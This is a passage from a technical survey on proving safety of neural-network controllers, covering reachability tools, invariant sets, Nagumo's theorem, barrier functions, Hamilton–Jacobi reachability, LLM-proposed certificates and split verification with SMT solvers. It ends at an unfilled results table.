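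CLIPPER is a branch-and-bound tool for bounded-time verification from September 2026. Akinwande and colleagues developed it and compared it with five other tools on 12 standard problems. CLIPPER chains together one copy of the network and the dynamics for each time step and computes linear bounds through the whole chain. When the bounds are too loose, it splits either a neuron or the range of a state variable at some time step, choosing the split it estimates will help most. Splitting states at intermediate times made the final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting states.

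CLIPPER proved the required property on six of the eight problems where the property holds, and computed reachable sets for the four where it does not. No other tool solved more than eight of the 12. On a simplified car with a 50-step horizon, CLIPPER took 79 seconds, while two earlier tools based on mixed-integer programs took 3,941 and 16,348 seconds. CORA, which uses more flexible shapes than boxes, took 13 seconds. Akinwande and colleagues think CORA was faster because the car's turning causes wrapping error in CLIPPER's boxes.

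CLIPPER's two modes show why tighter bounds do not automatically lead to proofs over unbounded time. By default, CLIPPER computes each box from the previous one, so an engineer could add the stopping rule of Bacci and colleagues. But each new box discards the relations between variables, and the resulting looser sets are less likely to fall inside the earlier ones. CLIPPER can instead preserve these relations by carrying linear bounds through from the starting states. If a set computed this way falls inside the earlier ones, that does not by itself prove invariance, so the engineer would still need a separate one-step check on the union of the sets.

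### Template polyhedra

Bacci and colleagues were the first to make the returning-set method work for neural controllers, according to *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024). Their controllers choose from a short list of actions, such as accelerating or braking. The network scores each action, and the controller takes the one with the highest score.

Bacci and colleagues enclose the reachable states in *template polyhedra*. A template is a fixed list of directions, and the polyhedron for a set is the smallest one whose faces are perpendicular to those directions. Boxes and octagons are special cases. To compute the next set, the tool takes each polyhedron Q in the current set, each action a and each direction δ, and solves this problem:

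maximise δ · x′ subject to

- x ∈ Q
- y = g(x) + d, where g(x) is what the sensors measure and d is a bounded sensor error
- the network gives action a the highest score at y
- x′ = f(x, a) + c, where c is a bounded disturbance

Here f(x, a) is the next state under action a, and c is a vector, not the unsafe set C. The maximum gives the position of one face of the new polyhedron. Encoding the network makes the maximization a mixed-integer linear program with one binary variable per ReLU neuron. If the dynamics differ between regions, the tool solves a separate problem for each region. For nonlinear dynamics, it divides the ranges of the relevant variables into small intervals and looks up an output interval for each one in a table.

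The choice of template matters in the cruise-control example, where a network controls a car following another that travels at 28 metres per second. Boxes do not preserve the relation between the two cars' positions, so the computed set soon includes a collision. Octagons preserve the distance between the cars, but they also record where the cars are on the road. Since the cars keep moving forward, each new octagon lies farther along and never falls inside an earlier one. Bacci and colleagues therefore designed a template that records the differences in position and speed but not the positions themselves. The resulting polyhedra are unbounded along the road, so a later one can lie inside an earlier one. This is the same remedy as using relative positions for two moving robots.

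The networks had two hidden layers of 64 neurons, or 32 for the bouncing ball. The tool had up to 300 seconds for each one:

| System | Template | Controllers proved safe | Average steps until the sets returned | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | box | 11 of 11 | 237 | 40 s |
| Bouncing ball | octagon | 11 of 11 | 203 | 47 s |
| Cruise control, exact sensors | custom | 20 of 22 | 467 | 171 s |
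| Cruise control, sensor error up to 0.05 | custom | 5 of 22 | 226 | 124 s |
| Cart-pole, 0.001-second steps | custom | 4 of 6 | 27 | 67 s |
| Cart-pole, 0.02-second steps | custom | 3 of 6 | 100 | 174 s |

In the cart-pole problem, a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright, and the state is unsafe if the pole tilts by more than 12 degrees. The custom template includes only the pole's angle and angular velocity, so the proof does not limit the cart's position. On a real track, the cart could run off the end.

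Some of the 17 cruise controllers not proved safe under small sensor errors may still be safe, because Bacci and colleagues' procedure is inconclusive when a computed set meets C and may also run out of time. The drop from 20 controllers proved safe to 5 therefore doesn't establish a loss of safety, although they interpret it as one. The cruise-control problem also seems to contain a misprint. As printed, the rear car can start only 30 metres behind the front car while travelling 8 metres per second faster, and it can slow by at most 1 metre per second every second. The gap would shrink by at least 32 metres before the speeds matched, so no controller could be safe from every starting state.

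In *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, two of the same researchers, Bacci and Parker (2022), return to a finite horizon. They use template polyhedra to compute an upper bound on the probability that a controller that chooses its actions at random will fail within k steps. A finite horizon makes sense for these controllers because they usually give every action some probability, however small, so an invariant set would have to remain safe under any sequence of actions.

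### Using a network verifier to check invariance

A template still requires someone to choose the directions. α,β-CROWN needs no template, but it accepts only boxes as input regions, and for the turning system no box is invariant. Li and colleagues get around this by describing S with a function V. They take a box B and let S contain the states in B where V(x) is below some threshold ρ. The verifier then checks that for every x in B, at least one of these holds:

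- V(x) ≥ ρ
- the next state is in B and has a lower value of V

The first option covers the states outside S, to which the proof does not apply. For states in S, the second option keeps the next state in B and its value of V below the threshold, so S is invariant. With V(x, y) = x² + y², ρ = 1 and B the square from −1 to 1, the turning system passes, and S is the open disc of radius 1. A check that required every state in B to stay in B would fail at the corners. Li and colleagues warn that checking the whole box in this way often fails even when a valid V exists.

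This method needs a suitable V, which engineers often train together with the controller. A regulator certifying a supplier's finished controller can't do that. *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (Song, Wang and Yang, 2026) addresses this case by changing the coordinates so that a box can be invariant.

### Reshaping the state space

Song and colleagues train an *invertible network* T, which gives every state x new coordinates z = T(x) and can convert them back exactly. In a common design, each layer leaves some variables unchanged and uses them to compute how much to stretch and shift the others. Because the unchanged variables are still available, the network can recompute the same stretch and shift and undo them. Several such layers, with different variables left unchanged from one layer to the next, can bend the space in complicated ways.

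In the new coordinates, the closed loop is

g(z) = T(f(T⁻¹(z)))

Suppose a box B satisfies g(B) ⊆ B, and let S contain the states that T sends into B. Then S is invariant under f:

1. Take any x in S. By definition, T(x) is in B.
2. Since g keeps B inside itself, g(T(x)) is in B.
3. But g(T(x)) = T(f(x)), so T(f(x)) is in B, which means that f(x) is in S.

For the turning system, T could stretch the plane outward along each ray from the origin so that every circle becomes a square. Each step then maps a square to a square 0.9 times as wide, so the check passes. A linear change of coordinates would not work, because it would turn boxes into parallelograms, and no parallelogram is invariant under this system.

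Linear changes of coordinates are enough for some systems. *Forward Invariance in Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2023) uses them to build nested boxes and sheared boxes around the states that a given neural controller leads to, and includes an eight-dimensional example. Song and colleagues object that this method can check a candidate set but does not specify how to find another if the check fails. This objection seems too strong, since Harapanahalli and colleagues obtain a family of nested boxes from one trajectory of an auxiliary system.

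### Training the coordinates

Song and colleagues fix B as the cube from −1 to 1 in every new coordinate and adjust T until the cube appears invariant. In each round of training, they:

1. Sample points inside the cube and on its surface, search for points whose trajectories stray farthest from it, and reuse difficult surface points from earlier rounds.
2. Run the closed loop for three steps from each point.
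3. Penalise any trajectory that leaves a slightly smaller cube, 0.995 times as wide, with extra weight on the worst quarter of each group of points.
4. Penalise T if the centre of the cube corresponds to a state far from the centre that domain experts prefer.

Aiming for the smaller cube leaves a margin of half a percent for looseness in the verifier's bounds. After training, α,β-CROWN treats T⁻¹, the controller, the dynamics and T as a single function and tries to prove that it maps B into B. The proof does not depend on the training samples, so the check fails if training missed an escaping trajectory.

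They tested the method on 45 controllers that they had trained by reinforcement learning:

| System | State variables | Neurons per controller | Controllers | Invariant sets found | Found by the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 128 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 128 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Vertical take-off aircraft | 6 | 24 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The baseline was the method of Yang and colleagues, which normally trains the controller and a Lyapunov function together. Song and colleagues kept the controller fixed, so the result is weak evidence of how well that method performs in its intended use. A Lyapunov function must also prove that the system converges to a target state, which invariance doesn't require. A controller that keeps a pendulum swaying slightly around the upright position may have an invariant set but no such function.

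The new method was considerably faster than the baseline on all 40 pendulum and cart-pole controllers and slower on the five aircraft controllers, where the baseline failed quickly. These comparisons are between successful searches and failed ones, so they don't show how much faster the new method would be if both succeeded. The aircraft controllers also had only 24 neurons each, so it is unclear how well the method works when both the state and the network are large.

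### Starting states outside the invariant set

An invariant set is of little use if it excludes most of the system's possible starting states. Song and colleagues therefore compared the volume of each set with that of a box domain experts preferred. The sets had 52 to 73% of the box's volume for the pendulum, 4 to 150% for the cart-pole, and only 0.016 to 0.025% for the aircraft.

The aircraft figure looks worse than it is because volume shrinks quickly in six dimensions. A box a quarter as wide as the preferred one in every variable would have 0.024% of its volume. But the sets also fill little of the boxes around them. A typical aircraft set has a volume of 0.012, while the box around it has a volume of about 4.2. Roughly 99.7% of the states in that box are therefore outside the set, even though each variable is within the set's range. An operator would have to compute T(x) from the whole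 state instead of checking the variables one at a time.

Whether a set is large enough depends on where the system starts. In the cart-pole problem of Bacci and colleagues, every variable starts between −0.05 and 0.05, so the starting box has a volume of 0.0001. The smallest cart-pole set of Song and colleagues is about 330 times as large, but volume alone doesn't show that it contains the starting box. The returning-set method constructs an invariant set that contains every starting state.

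A set can also be too large to prove safety. The method of Song and colleagues finds an invariant set without using C, so an engineer must check separately that the two do not intersect. For a physical system, this check must also allow for motion between time steps. The cart-pole sets have a median width of 0.63 radians in the pole's angle, or about 18 degrees either way. A set that wide contains states beyond the 12-degree limit of Bacci and colleagues, so it cannot prove that the pole stays within that limit. Cutting off the unsafe part might leave a set that is no longer invariant.

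Song and colleagues point out that nobody knows the largest invariant set for their systems. If the method finds only a small set, training may have missed a larger one, or the controller may be safe from only a few states. For the two-variable pendulum, the method of Ye and colleagues might help distinguish these cases. Its outer approximation contains every set that any admissible controller could make invariant, so it gives an upper limit on the size. But that limit may be far larger than the largest invariant set for a particular controller.

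An engineer can also cover more starting states without enlarging any single set. The union of several invariant sets is invariant, so repeated training runs with different preferred centres could each contribute one. A fixed-horizon tool can add states farther away by proving that every trajectory from them avoids C until it enters S. If S is invariant and lies outside C, those trajectories never enter C. The problems on which Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER already require a proof that the system reaches a goal while avoiding unsafe states, so only the goal's invariance remains to be proved. If the robot starts between 5 and 6 metres away, two forward steps bring the clearance to between 2.75 and 3 metres, inside the invariant set from 1 to 3 metres, and the one-step check covers all later times.

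## Continuous time: boundary conditions, barrier functions and value functions

The one-step check works because every time t has a next time t + 1. Physical motion has no next instant, since between any two times there is always another. If the robot beside the parked cars moves continuously and the network sets its sideways velocity, the closed loop becomes a differential equation,

x′ = f(x)

where x′ is the rate of change of the state, and f(x) is now a velocity instead of the next state.

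The condition that every state in S stays in S for some short time is too weak to replace the inductive step. Let x′ = 1 and let S contain every x below 1. A state at 0.9 stays in S for a tenth of a second and a state at 0.99 for a hundredth, so every state in S satisfies the condition. But a system that starts at 0 leaves S after one second. The condition fails to prevent this because the short times shrink as x approaches 1, and infinitely many of them add up to only one second.

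Ghorbal and Sogokon (2020), in *Characterizing Positively Invariant Sets*, instead use *real induction*. To prove a statement for every time t ≥ 0, one proves three things:

1. The statement holds at time 0.
2. If it holds at time t, it also holds for some time after t.
3. If it holds throughout some interval just before t, it also holds at t.

Suppose the statement fails at some time, and let t* be the latest time before which it never fails. By lines 1 and 2, t* is greater than 0. The statement holds at every time before t*, so by line 3 it holds at t*, and by line 2 it holds for some time after t*. This contradicts the choice of t*.

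In the example, line 3 fails because x is below 1 at every time before 1 but equals 1 at time 1. If S is closed, meaning that it contains its boundary, line 3 always holds, because a continuous trajectory cannot be in S at every time before t and outside it at t. Line 2 holds for any state in the interior of S, because the state needs some time to reach the boundary, so line 2 only has to be checked for states on the boundary.

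### Nagumo's theorem

Nagumo proved in 1942 that a closed set S is positively invariant if and only if, at every point x on its boundary, the velocity f(x) points into S or along the boundary. The theorem assumes that each starting state of the system has only one possible trajectory.

Often S contains the states where some differentiable function g is at most zero. If the gradient ∇g is nonzero wherever g = 0, the condition becomes

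∇g(x) · f(x) ≤ 0 wherever g(x) = 0

The left-hand side is the rate at which g changes along the trajectory, written g′(x).

For the robot, let S contain all clearances of at least 1 centimetre. Its boundary is a single point, where the sound network moves the robot away from the cars at about 0.5 metres per second. S is therefore positively invariant, and the proof needs only one evaluation of the network. The faulty network fails because it moves the robot towards the cars at 0.05 metres per second at that point.

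In discrete time, checking the boundary is not enough, because a single step can go from deep inside S to a point outside it. The robot whose wheels respond four times as strongly did this when it moved 8 metres from a clearance of 6 metres. In continuous time, the same robot slows down as its clearance approaches 2 metres, and the clearance never falls below that. This holds only if the network updates its command continuously. If the network reads the clearance once a second and holds its command in between, the robot crashes as before.

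### Why uniqueness matters

Suppose a system starts at x = 0 and follows

x′ = 3x^(2/3)

The velocity at 0 is zero, so one solution stays there forever. But x(t) = t³ is also a solution, since its rate of change is 3t², which equals 3(t³)^(2/3). The set {x ≤ 0} passes the boundary check, yet the second solution leaves it immediately after t = 0. Ghorbal and Sogokon note that Nagumo's original result did not require unique solutions and concerned *weak* invariance, meaning that at least one solution stays in the set.

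Solutions are unique if f is *Lipschitz continuous*, meaning that a small change in the state changes the velocity by at most a fixed multiple of that change. The function 3x^(2/3) violates this at 0, where its slope is infinite. A ReLU network is Lipschitz continuous because it consists of finitely many linear pieces, so the closed loop is also Lipschitz continuous if the physical dynamics are. Controllers that switch abruptly between actions, such as accelerating and braking, need separate analysis because f jumps at each switch.

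### Barrier functions

A *barrier function* proves safety without describing the reachable states. Prajna and Jadbabaie (2004), in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, look for a differentiable function B that separates the starting states from C. In continuous time, these conditions are enough:

- B(x) > 0 for every x in C
- B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state
- B′(x) ≤ 0 for every x in the operating domain

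Along any trajectory, B starts at or below zero and never increases, so it never becomes positive. Since B is positive throughout C, the trajectory never enters C. The argument applies to each solution separately, so solutions need not be unique. If there are disturbances, the third condition must hold for all of them. As in the containment proof, the result covers only trajectories that stay in the operating domain.

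In discrete time, the third condition becomes:

- if B(x) ≤ 0, then B(f(x)) ≤ 0

Prajna and Jadbabaie use this form for sudden changes of state in *hybrid systems*, which combine continuous motion with discrete jumps. To prove that this form works, let U be the set where B is positive. U contains C but no starting state, and no state outside U leads into it. These are the three conditions on a strengthened unsafe set, so safety follows by ordinary induction.

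When the dynamics are polynomial, Prajna and Jadbabaie search for a polynomial B. They prove that an expression is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares, as in x² − 2x + 2 = (x − 1)² + 1². The search is a *convex* optimisation problem, in which every local optimum is also a global one. If the degrees of the polynomials are fixed, the computation required grows only polynomially with the number of state variables.

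Prajna (2005), in *Optimization-Based Methods for Nonlinear and Hybrid Systems Verification*, proves that, under some technical conditions, a barrier function exists if and only if the system is safe. However, that function may be too complicated to find or check. (For random disturbances, *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* uses similar functions to bound the probability of reaching C.)

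### A boundary condition that is too weak

The main theorem of Prajna and Jadbabaie requires B′(x) ≤ 0 only where B(x) = 0. This resembles Nagumo's condition but does not require the gradient to be nonzero, and the theorem is false as stated. Let x′ = 1, with the system starting at −1 and C containing every x ≥ 1. The function B = x³ is positive on C and negative at the start. It is zero only at x = 0, where B′ = 3x² = 0. All the conditions hold, but the system enters C after two seconds.

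A function can cross zero at a point where its slope is zero, but their proof assumes that B cannot become positive if its rate of change is zero or negative when it reaches zero. Since B = x³, its rate of change 3x² equals 3B^(2/3). This is the equation from the uniqueness example, whose solutions can leave 0, although the state itself has only one possible trajectory.

There are several ways to repair the condition:

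- *Require B′ ≤ 0 everywhere.* This is the version proved above, and Prajna and Jadbabaie also give it.
- *Require B′ < 0 wherever B = 0.* If B became positive, its rate of change could not have been negative at the last moment when B was zero. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, use this version.
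- *Require a nonzero gradient wherever B = 0.* If f is also Lipschitz continuous, Nagumo's theorem applies.
- *Limit B′ away from the boundary too.* One such condition is B′ ≤ κ|B| everywhere, for some constant κ. Once B is positive, it can then grow at most exponentially, and exponential growth from zero stays at zero. Konda, Ames and Coogan, in *Characterizing Safety*, develop conditions of this kind, which don't require assumptions about the gradient.

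The creeping network shows how the repairs differ. In continuous time, let

x′ = −0.5·ReLU(x − 1) + 0.5·ReLU(−x − 1)

with C = (−1, 1), so that touching the obstacle is allowed. A system that starts at 3 approaches 1 but never passes it. Let B = 1 − x.

| Condition on B | B = x³ with x′ = 1 (unsafe) | Creeping network (safe) |
|---|---|---|
| B′ ≤ 0 where B = 0 | accepted | accepted |
| B′ ≤ 0 everywhere | rejected | rejected |
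| B′ < 0 where B = 0 | rejected | rejected |
| B′ ≤ 0 and nonzero gradient where B = 0 | rejected | accepted |
| B′ ≤ κ\|B\| everywhere | rejected | accepted, with κ = 0.5 |

The creeping network fails the strict condition for every choice of B, because the system comes to rest on the boundary and has no margin. For systems with a margin, the strict condition suits numerical verifiers, because they can prove that a quantity is below zero more easily than they can prove that it is exactly zero.

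### Lyapunov level sets

A Lyapunov function V, which decreases as the system moves toward a target state, also provides barrier functions. Since V never increases, each set {V ≤ c} is positively invariant. If V exceeds c throughout C, then B = V − c is a barrier function.

Harapanahalli and Coogan (2024), in *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs*, use a simple mechanical system as an example. Its position p and velocity v follow

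p′ = v and v′ = −2p − 3v

One Lyapunov function for the system is V = 5p² + 2pv + v², because V′ = −4p² − 4v². The largest position in the set {V ≤ c} is √c/2, so if there is a wall at p = 1, the set does not reach it for any c below 4. Starting at rest at p = 0.8 gives V = 3.2, so the system never hits the wall. Starting at rest at p = 0.95 gives V of about 4.5, so V cannot be used to show that the system avoids the wall, even though the system moves straight back towards 0.

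If a verifier has checked V only in a bounded region, the level set must lie inside that region. A continuous trajectory cannot jump over the region's edge, so the proof does not need the wide ring that Ledesma Martin and Pauli used in discrete time.

Verifiers have trouble at the target itself, where V is zero and cannot decrease further. In a discrete-time example, Li and colleagues therefore have α,β-CROWN check the condition

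V(f(x)) < 0.9·V(x) + 0.000001

This allows V to rise slightly when the state is very close to the target. Larger level sets remain invariant, because if V(x) ≤ c and c is at least 0.00001, the right-hand side is at most c. Li and colleagues also show a simplified condition without the factor 0.9, under which V could rise a little at every step and the state could eventually leave any level set.

### Value functions

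*Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* computes a function that separates safe states from unsafe ones directly from the dynamics. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, start with a margin l(x) that is positive outside C and at most zero inside it, such as the signed distance to an obstacle. For a given controller, the *value function* W_T(x) is the smallest margin that a trajectory from x has during the next T seconds:

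W_T(x) = the minimum of l(x(t)) for 0 ≤ t ≤ T

If there are disturbances, W_T(x) is the smallest margin that any of them can cause. The states with W_T(x) ≤ 0 form the *backward reachable tube*, from which the system can enter C within T seconds. The tube's boundary is the set where W_T is zero.

For the car that brakes at full strength, the margin is its distance d from the wall. At 5 metres per second, the value is d − 4.5 for a horizon of one second, d − 8 for two, and d − 12.5 for five or more. The subtracted numbers are the critical distances from the backward search. A car that starts 15 metres from the wall at this speed has a value of 2.5 for horizons of five seconds or more, so it stops 2.5 metres short of the wall.

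In discrete time, one can compute the value function step by step, starting from W₀ = l:

Wₖ₊₁(x) = min{l(x), Wₖ(f(x))}

The smallest margin is either the present one or the smallest margin from the next state onward. A state has Wₖ₊₁ ≤ 0 if it is in C or leads to a state with Wₖ ≤ 0, so these sets are the same as those in the backward fixed-point iteration. Letting the time step shrink to zero gives the Hamilton–Jacobi equation:

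min{∇W · f − ∂W/∂T, l − W} = 0

If the smallest margin occurs now, W = l. If it occurs later, W is smaller than l and changes with the horizon at the rate ∇W · f.

When the controller can still be chosen, the standard method assumes the best control input and the worst disturbance, so the tube contains the states from which no controller can guarantee safety. As with controlled invariance, a state outside this tube may still be dangerous under a particular network. Lin and colleagues instead fix the controller. When the controller is a neural network, they use a verifier to bound its commands in each state and assume the worst command within those bounds. This can only lower the computed value, so the tube may be too large but not too small. They use a finite horizon and focus on errors in the estimated state.

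### When the tube stops growing

A finite-horizon tube does not cover what happens after the horizon. Suppose, though, that the tube for T + s seconds is the same as the tube for T seconds, for some s > 0. Then a system that starts outside the tube cannot enter it within s seconds, because its starting state would then belong to the longer tube. By induction in steps of length s, the system never enters the tube. The tube therefore contains every state that ever leads to C, and the remaining states form the maximal invariant set.

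Software often stops computing the value function once it changes by less than some tolerance, but a small change does not prove convergence. With the faulty network, the value at any positive clearance falls by 5 centimetres for each extra second of horizon. A program that compares values at horizons one second apart and accepts changes below 10 centimetres would stop immediately and classify a robot 1 metre from the cars as safe.

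Standard solvers store the value function on a grid, whose size grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as does the number of boxes in the work of Ye and colleagues. With 100 points along each axis, a grid for six state variables holds a trillion values, which take up about 8 terabytes at 8 bytes per value. The solver must also update these values many times.

A neural network can represent the value function without a grid, but training reduces errors only at sampled states. A car 12.45 metres from the wall at 5 metres per second has a true value of −0.05, so it will crash. If the network overestimates this value by 0.1, its output is 0.05 and the car appears safe.

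The learned function can still be a useful candidate barrier function. Once the true value function W has converged, it never decreases along a trajectory, because the rest of the trajectory contains no new dangers. So for any ε > 0, the function ε − W is at most zero at every starting state with W ≥ ε, is positive throughout C, and never increases along a trajectory. An engineer can substitute the learned function for W and check these barrier conditions with a network verifier.

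### Checking a set face by face

For a box, Nagumo's condition separates into one inequality per face. On the face where a variable is at its upper limit, that variable must not be increasing, and on the face where it is at its lower limit, it must not be decreasing. A box in n dimensions has 2n faces, so the number of inequalities grows only linearly with the number of variables.

Harapanahalli and colleagues bound the relevant velocity over each face by combining CROWN's linear bounds on the network with the dynamics. This preserves the connection between a deviation and the command that corrects it.

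Letting each face of a box move at its computed bound gives further invariant boxes. This defines an *embedding system*, whose state consists of the upper and lower limits of the box. If every face moves inward or stays still at first, the same holds at all later times. Each box is then invariant, and the boxes shrink towards a limiting box that attracts every trajectory that starts in the first box. Running the embedding system backward can enlarge the boxes until the condition on the faces fails.

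They tested the method on a vehicle following a leader, with eight state variables in total. A network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons controlled the leader. After a linear change of coordinates, proving the first set invariant took 0.38 seconds, and computing a family of 93 nested sets took 40 seconds. In the first set, the leader stays within 0.06 units of its resting position along each axis. The nearest obstacle used in training was about 3.4 units away, so this set alone gives little information about how the leader behaves near obstacles.

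Boxes fail as invariant sets for most vehicles because velocity determines how position changes. Harapanahalli and Coogan show this with their mechanical system and the box where p and v both lie between −1 and 1. At the corner (1, 1), position increases at a rate of 1, so the state leaves the box. No force can prevent this, because force changes position only through velocity.

Adding the constraint −1 ≤ p + v ≤ 1 cuts off that corner and the opposite one, leaving a hexagon. With the controller above, three of its faces satisfy Nagumo's condition for these reasons:

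- On the face p = 1, the new constraint gives v ≤ 0, so the position is not increasing.
- On the face v = 1, p is between −1 and 0, so v′ = −2p − 3 is at most −1.
- On the face p + v = 1, the sum changes at the rate −2(p + v) = −2.

The other three faces are mirror images, so the hexagon is positively invariant. To check such sets automatically, Harapanahalli and Coogan treat p, v and p + v as three variables and apply the box method, using the relation between them to narrow each face. For the face p + v = 1, this gives a bound of −4/3 instead of the exact −2, which is looser but sufficient.

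### Training a controller together with its certificate

A controller trained only for performance may have no invariant set that a verifier can find. Harapanahalli and Coogan therefore choose a polytope in advance and train the network to make it invariant. At each training step, they penalise every face whose computed velocity bound does not point inward by at least a small margin. Once no bound points outward, the polytope is invariant.

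Harapanahalli and Coogan compared this method with FI-ODE, which trains a network first and then verifies a Lyapunov level set by sampling its boundary. On a segway with three state variables and 2% uncertainty in each physical parameter, their method took 150 seconds, including 139 seconds of setup, while FI-ODE took 2,758 seconds. But FI-ODE's invariant set had about 100 times the volume, which makes it nearly five times as wide in each direction. They suspect their set was smaller because they fixed its shape before training, whereas FI-ODE could adjust the shape of its set.

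The method also scaled to a chain of 28 vehicles with 56 state variables. Setup took 478 seconds and training took 1,040. The vehicles shared one small network whose only task was to keep the polytope invariant, so the experiment does not show how much such a guarantee would reduce performance.

The certificate is often itself a neural network. Li and colleagues describe a common procedure that trains the controller and certificate on sampled states, runs a verifier, adds any counterexamples to the training data and repeats. This can take many rounds of training and verification.

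Kranzlmüller and colleagues remove the separate verification when training a barrier function for a given system. Their training loss comes from bounds over whole sets:

1. They propagate the unsafe set through the network and penalise a lower bound on B that is not positive.
2. They propagate the starting set and penalise an upper bound on B that is above zero.
3. They repeatedly split the state space and discard pieces that cannot contain a state with B = 0. On the remaining pieces, they penalise an upper bound on B′ that is not negative.

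A loss of zero proves safety because the bounds cover every state in these sets. In ordinary training, zero loss shows only that the conditions hold at the sampled states. Line 3 has to be repeated throughout training because the set where B = 0 moves whenever the network's weights change.

### Very large systems with a special structure

*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* reports neural barrier functions for a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables and a traffic network with 1,000. These systems are *monotone*, meaning that increasing any part of the current state never decreases any part of the next one. The unsafe sets are also *upper closed*, so increasing any part of an unsafe state leaves it unsafe. In a traffic network, for example, adding cars to one road never reduces the number of cars on any road later, and adding cars to an overcrowded network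 leaves it overcrowded.

With these properties, the next state from a box's upper corner is at least as large as the next state from any other point in the box, so it is the worst case. One simulator run from that corner can therefore cover the whole box, even if the equations are unknown. Under additional assumptions about how the state space is divided, the number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of variables.

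The discrete-time robot beside the cars is also monotone, since starting farther away never leaves it closer a second later. From a clearance of 0 it moves to 0.5 metres, so from any positive clearance it ends up at least 0.5 metres away. If the wheels respond four times as strongly, this shortcut fails, because the next clearance is 4 − x for any x above 2, which falls as x grows. The shortcut also fails for an obstacle in the middle of a room, because the robot can be safe on both sides of it and the safe set is therefore not upper closed. A non-monotone system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, as Harapanahalli and colleagues do with their boxes, but the resulting bounds can be loose.

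### Certificates proposed by a language model

A certificate can also be a formula. In *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes a formula for the certificate and, if needed, one for the controller. Software lists the conditions that the formulas must satisfy and sends most of them to *SMT solvers*, which search for values that violate a condition and can sometimes prove that none exist. When the solvers cannot handle or settle a condition, the language model writes a proof for the proof-checking program Lean to verify. Counterexamples and failed proofs guide the language model's next proposal.

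In one example, the system starts within 0.6 units of the origin and must avoid a disc of radius 1 centred at (2, 2). The proposed barrier function is equivalent to B = x₁² + x₂² − 1, so the barrier is a circle of radius 1 around the origin. SMT solvers proved that B is negative on the starting set and positive on the unsafe disc, and that the controller respects its limits. But the formula for B′ contains a cosine, and the only suitable solver ran out of time. On its third attempt, the language model produced a valid Lean proof that B′ is at most −0.3 everywhere on the circle.

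Cao and colleagues tested the system on 105 stability and safety problems, 25 of which had at least five state variables. It solved 81, including 8 of 14 newly constructed high-dimensional ones. Without feedback, the model's first proposals solved 63. The system solved 57 using only SMT solvers and 60 using only Lean. The controllers in these problems are formulas, so the results do not show that the method would work for a large neural network.

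Cao and colleagues also compared LLM2Cert with five earlier methods on 51 problems that at least one of the five supported. LLM2Cert solved 40. The earlier methods reported 19 successes, but only 11 passed when Cao and colleagues checked the exact conditions. Some tools had accepted small numerical violations or ignored states close to the target.

Cao and colleagues also proved in Lean that their certificate conditions imply stability or safety. Prajna and Jadbabaie's main theorem could not have been proved in Lean as stated, because B = x³ is a counterexample.

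## Sharing the inductive step between a network verifier and a theorem prover

The inductive step is hard to check for a controller with thousands of neurons, because a single query has to contain the whole network and all the physics. SMT solvers can reason about many kinds of nonlinear physics, but they do not scale to large networks. Network verifiers do, but most accept only linear conditions on the network's inputs and outputs.

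Zhou and Tripakis tried to check the whole inductive step with network verifiers, but the tools could not handle a rule such as x′ = x + 0.1a, which combines the network's input x with its output a. They therefore divided the step between a network verifier and an SMT solver. Some network verifiers can now handle such rules. Song and colleagues, for example, used α,β-CROWN to analyse the controller and the dynamics as a single function.

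### Bridge predicates

The two tools communicate through a *bridge predicate*, a statement about the state and the command together. The proof then needs two smaller conditions:

- *Network condition:* if the state satisfies the invariant and the command is the network's, the bridge holds.
- *Physics condition:* if the bridge holds for a state and a command, the next state satisfies the invariant.

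Together, the two conditions imply the inductive step. The network verifier proves the network condition without a model of the physics, and the SMT solver proves the physics condition without the network. If the invariant is inductive, a bridge always exists, because the bridge can state the network's exact command in every state. But that bridge saves no work because it contains the whole network, so a useful bridge has to be much simpler.

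It usually can't be a statement about the command alone. Take the robot beside the parked cars, with the invariant that its clearance is between 1 and 3 metres. The network's commands in this range run from 0.5 metres inward to 0.25 metres outward. A bridge that says only −0.5 ≤ u ≤ 0.25 lets a robot at 1 metre move half a metre inward, to 0.5 metres, although the network gives that command only at 3 metres. Any other bridge about the command alone has the same problem, because it has to allow −0.5 and can't say where. A bridge with two cases works:

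- If 1 ≤ x ≤ 2, then 0 ≤ u ≤ 0.25, so the next clearance is between 1 and 2.25 metres.
- If 2 ≤ x ≤ 3, then −0.5 ≤ u ≤ 0, so the next clearance is between 1.5 and 3 metres.

Zhou and Tripakis make the same point with their counter, where a bridge that allows "add 1" in every state lets the counter go from 3 to 4.

Their algorithm finds the cases automatically:

1. Take a region, initially the whole candidate invariant, and have the network verifier bound the commands over it.
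2. Ask the SMT solver whether every state in the region, combined with every command within the bounds, leads back into the candidate. If so, the region and its bounds become one case of the bridge.
3. If every such combination leads *out* of the candidate, stop, because the candidate is not inductive.
4. Otherwise, halve the region along each state variable and repeat with the pieces.

The network condition holds automatically, since every case uses bounds that the verifier has proved. But the algorithm may run forever. Suppose a network outputs 3 − x, which takes the robot to exactly 3 metres from any position. The candidate is invariant, but on the piece from 2 to 2.1 metres the commands range from 0.9 to 1, and a robot at 2.1 metres with a command of 1 would reach 3.1 metres. Splitting the piece further shrinks the overshoot but never removes it, because this system, like the creeping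 network, has no margin for loose bounds.

Zhou and Tripakis tested the algorithm on an object moving in a plane, with x′ = x + 0.1a and y′ = y + 0.1b, where a and b are the network's outputs. The object had to stay in a rectangle, and the candidate invariant was a slightly smaller rectangle. In a second version, an unpredictable factor between 0.5 and 1 scaled each movement. They trained nine networks for each version and compared the algorithm with a single query to the SMT solver Z3, with a limit of one hour:

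| Neurons | Single query, exact motion | Single query, uncertain motion | Bridge, exact motion | Bridge, uncertain motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
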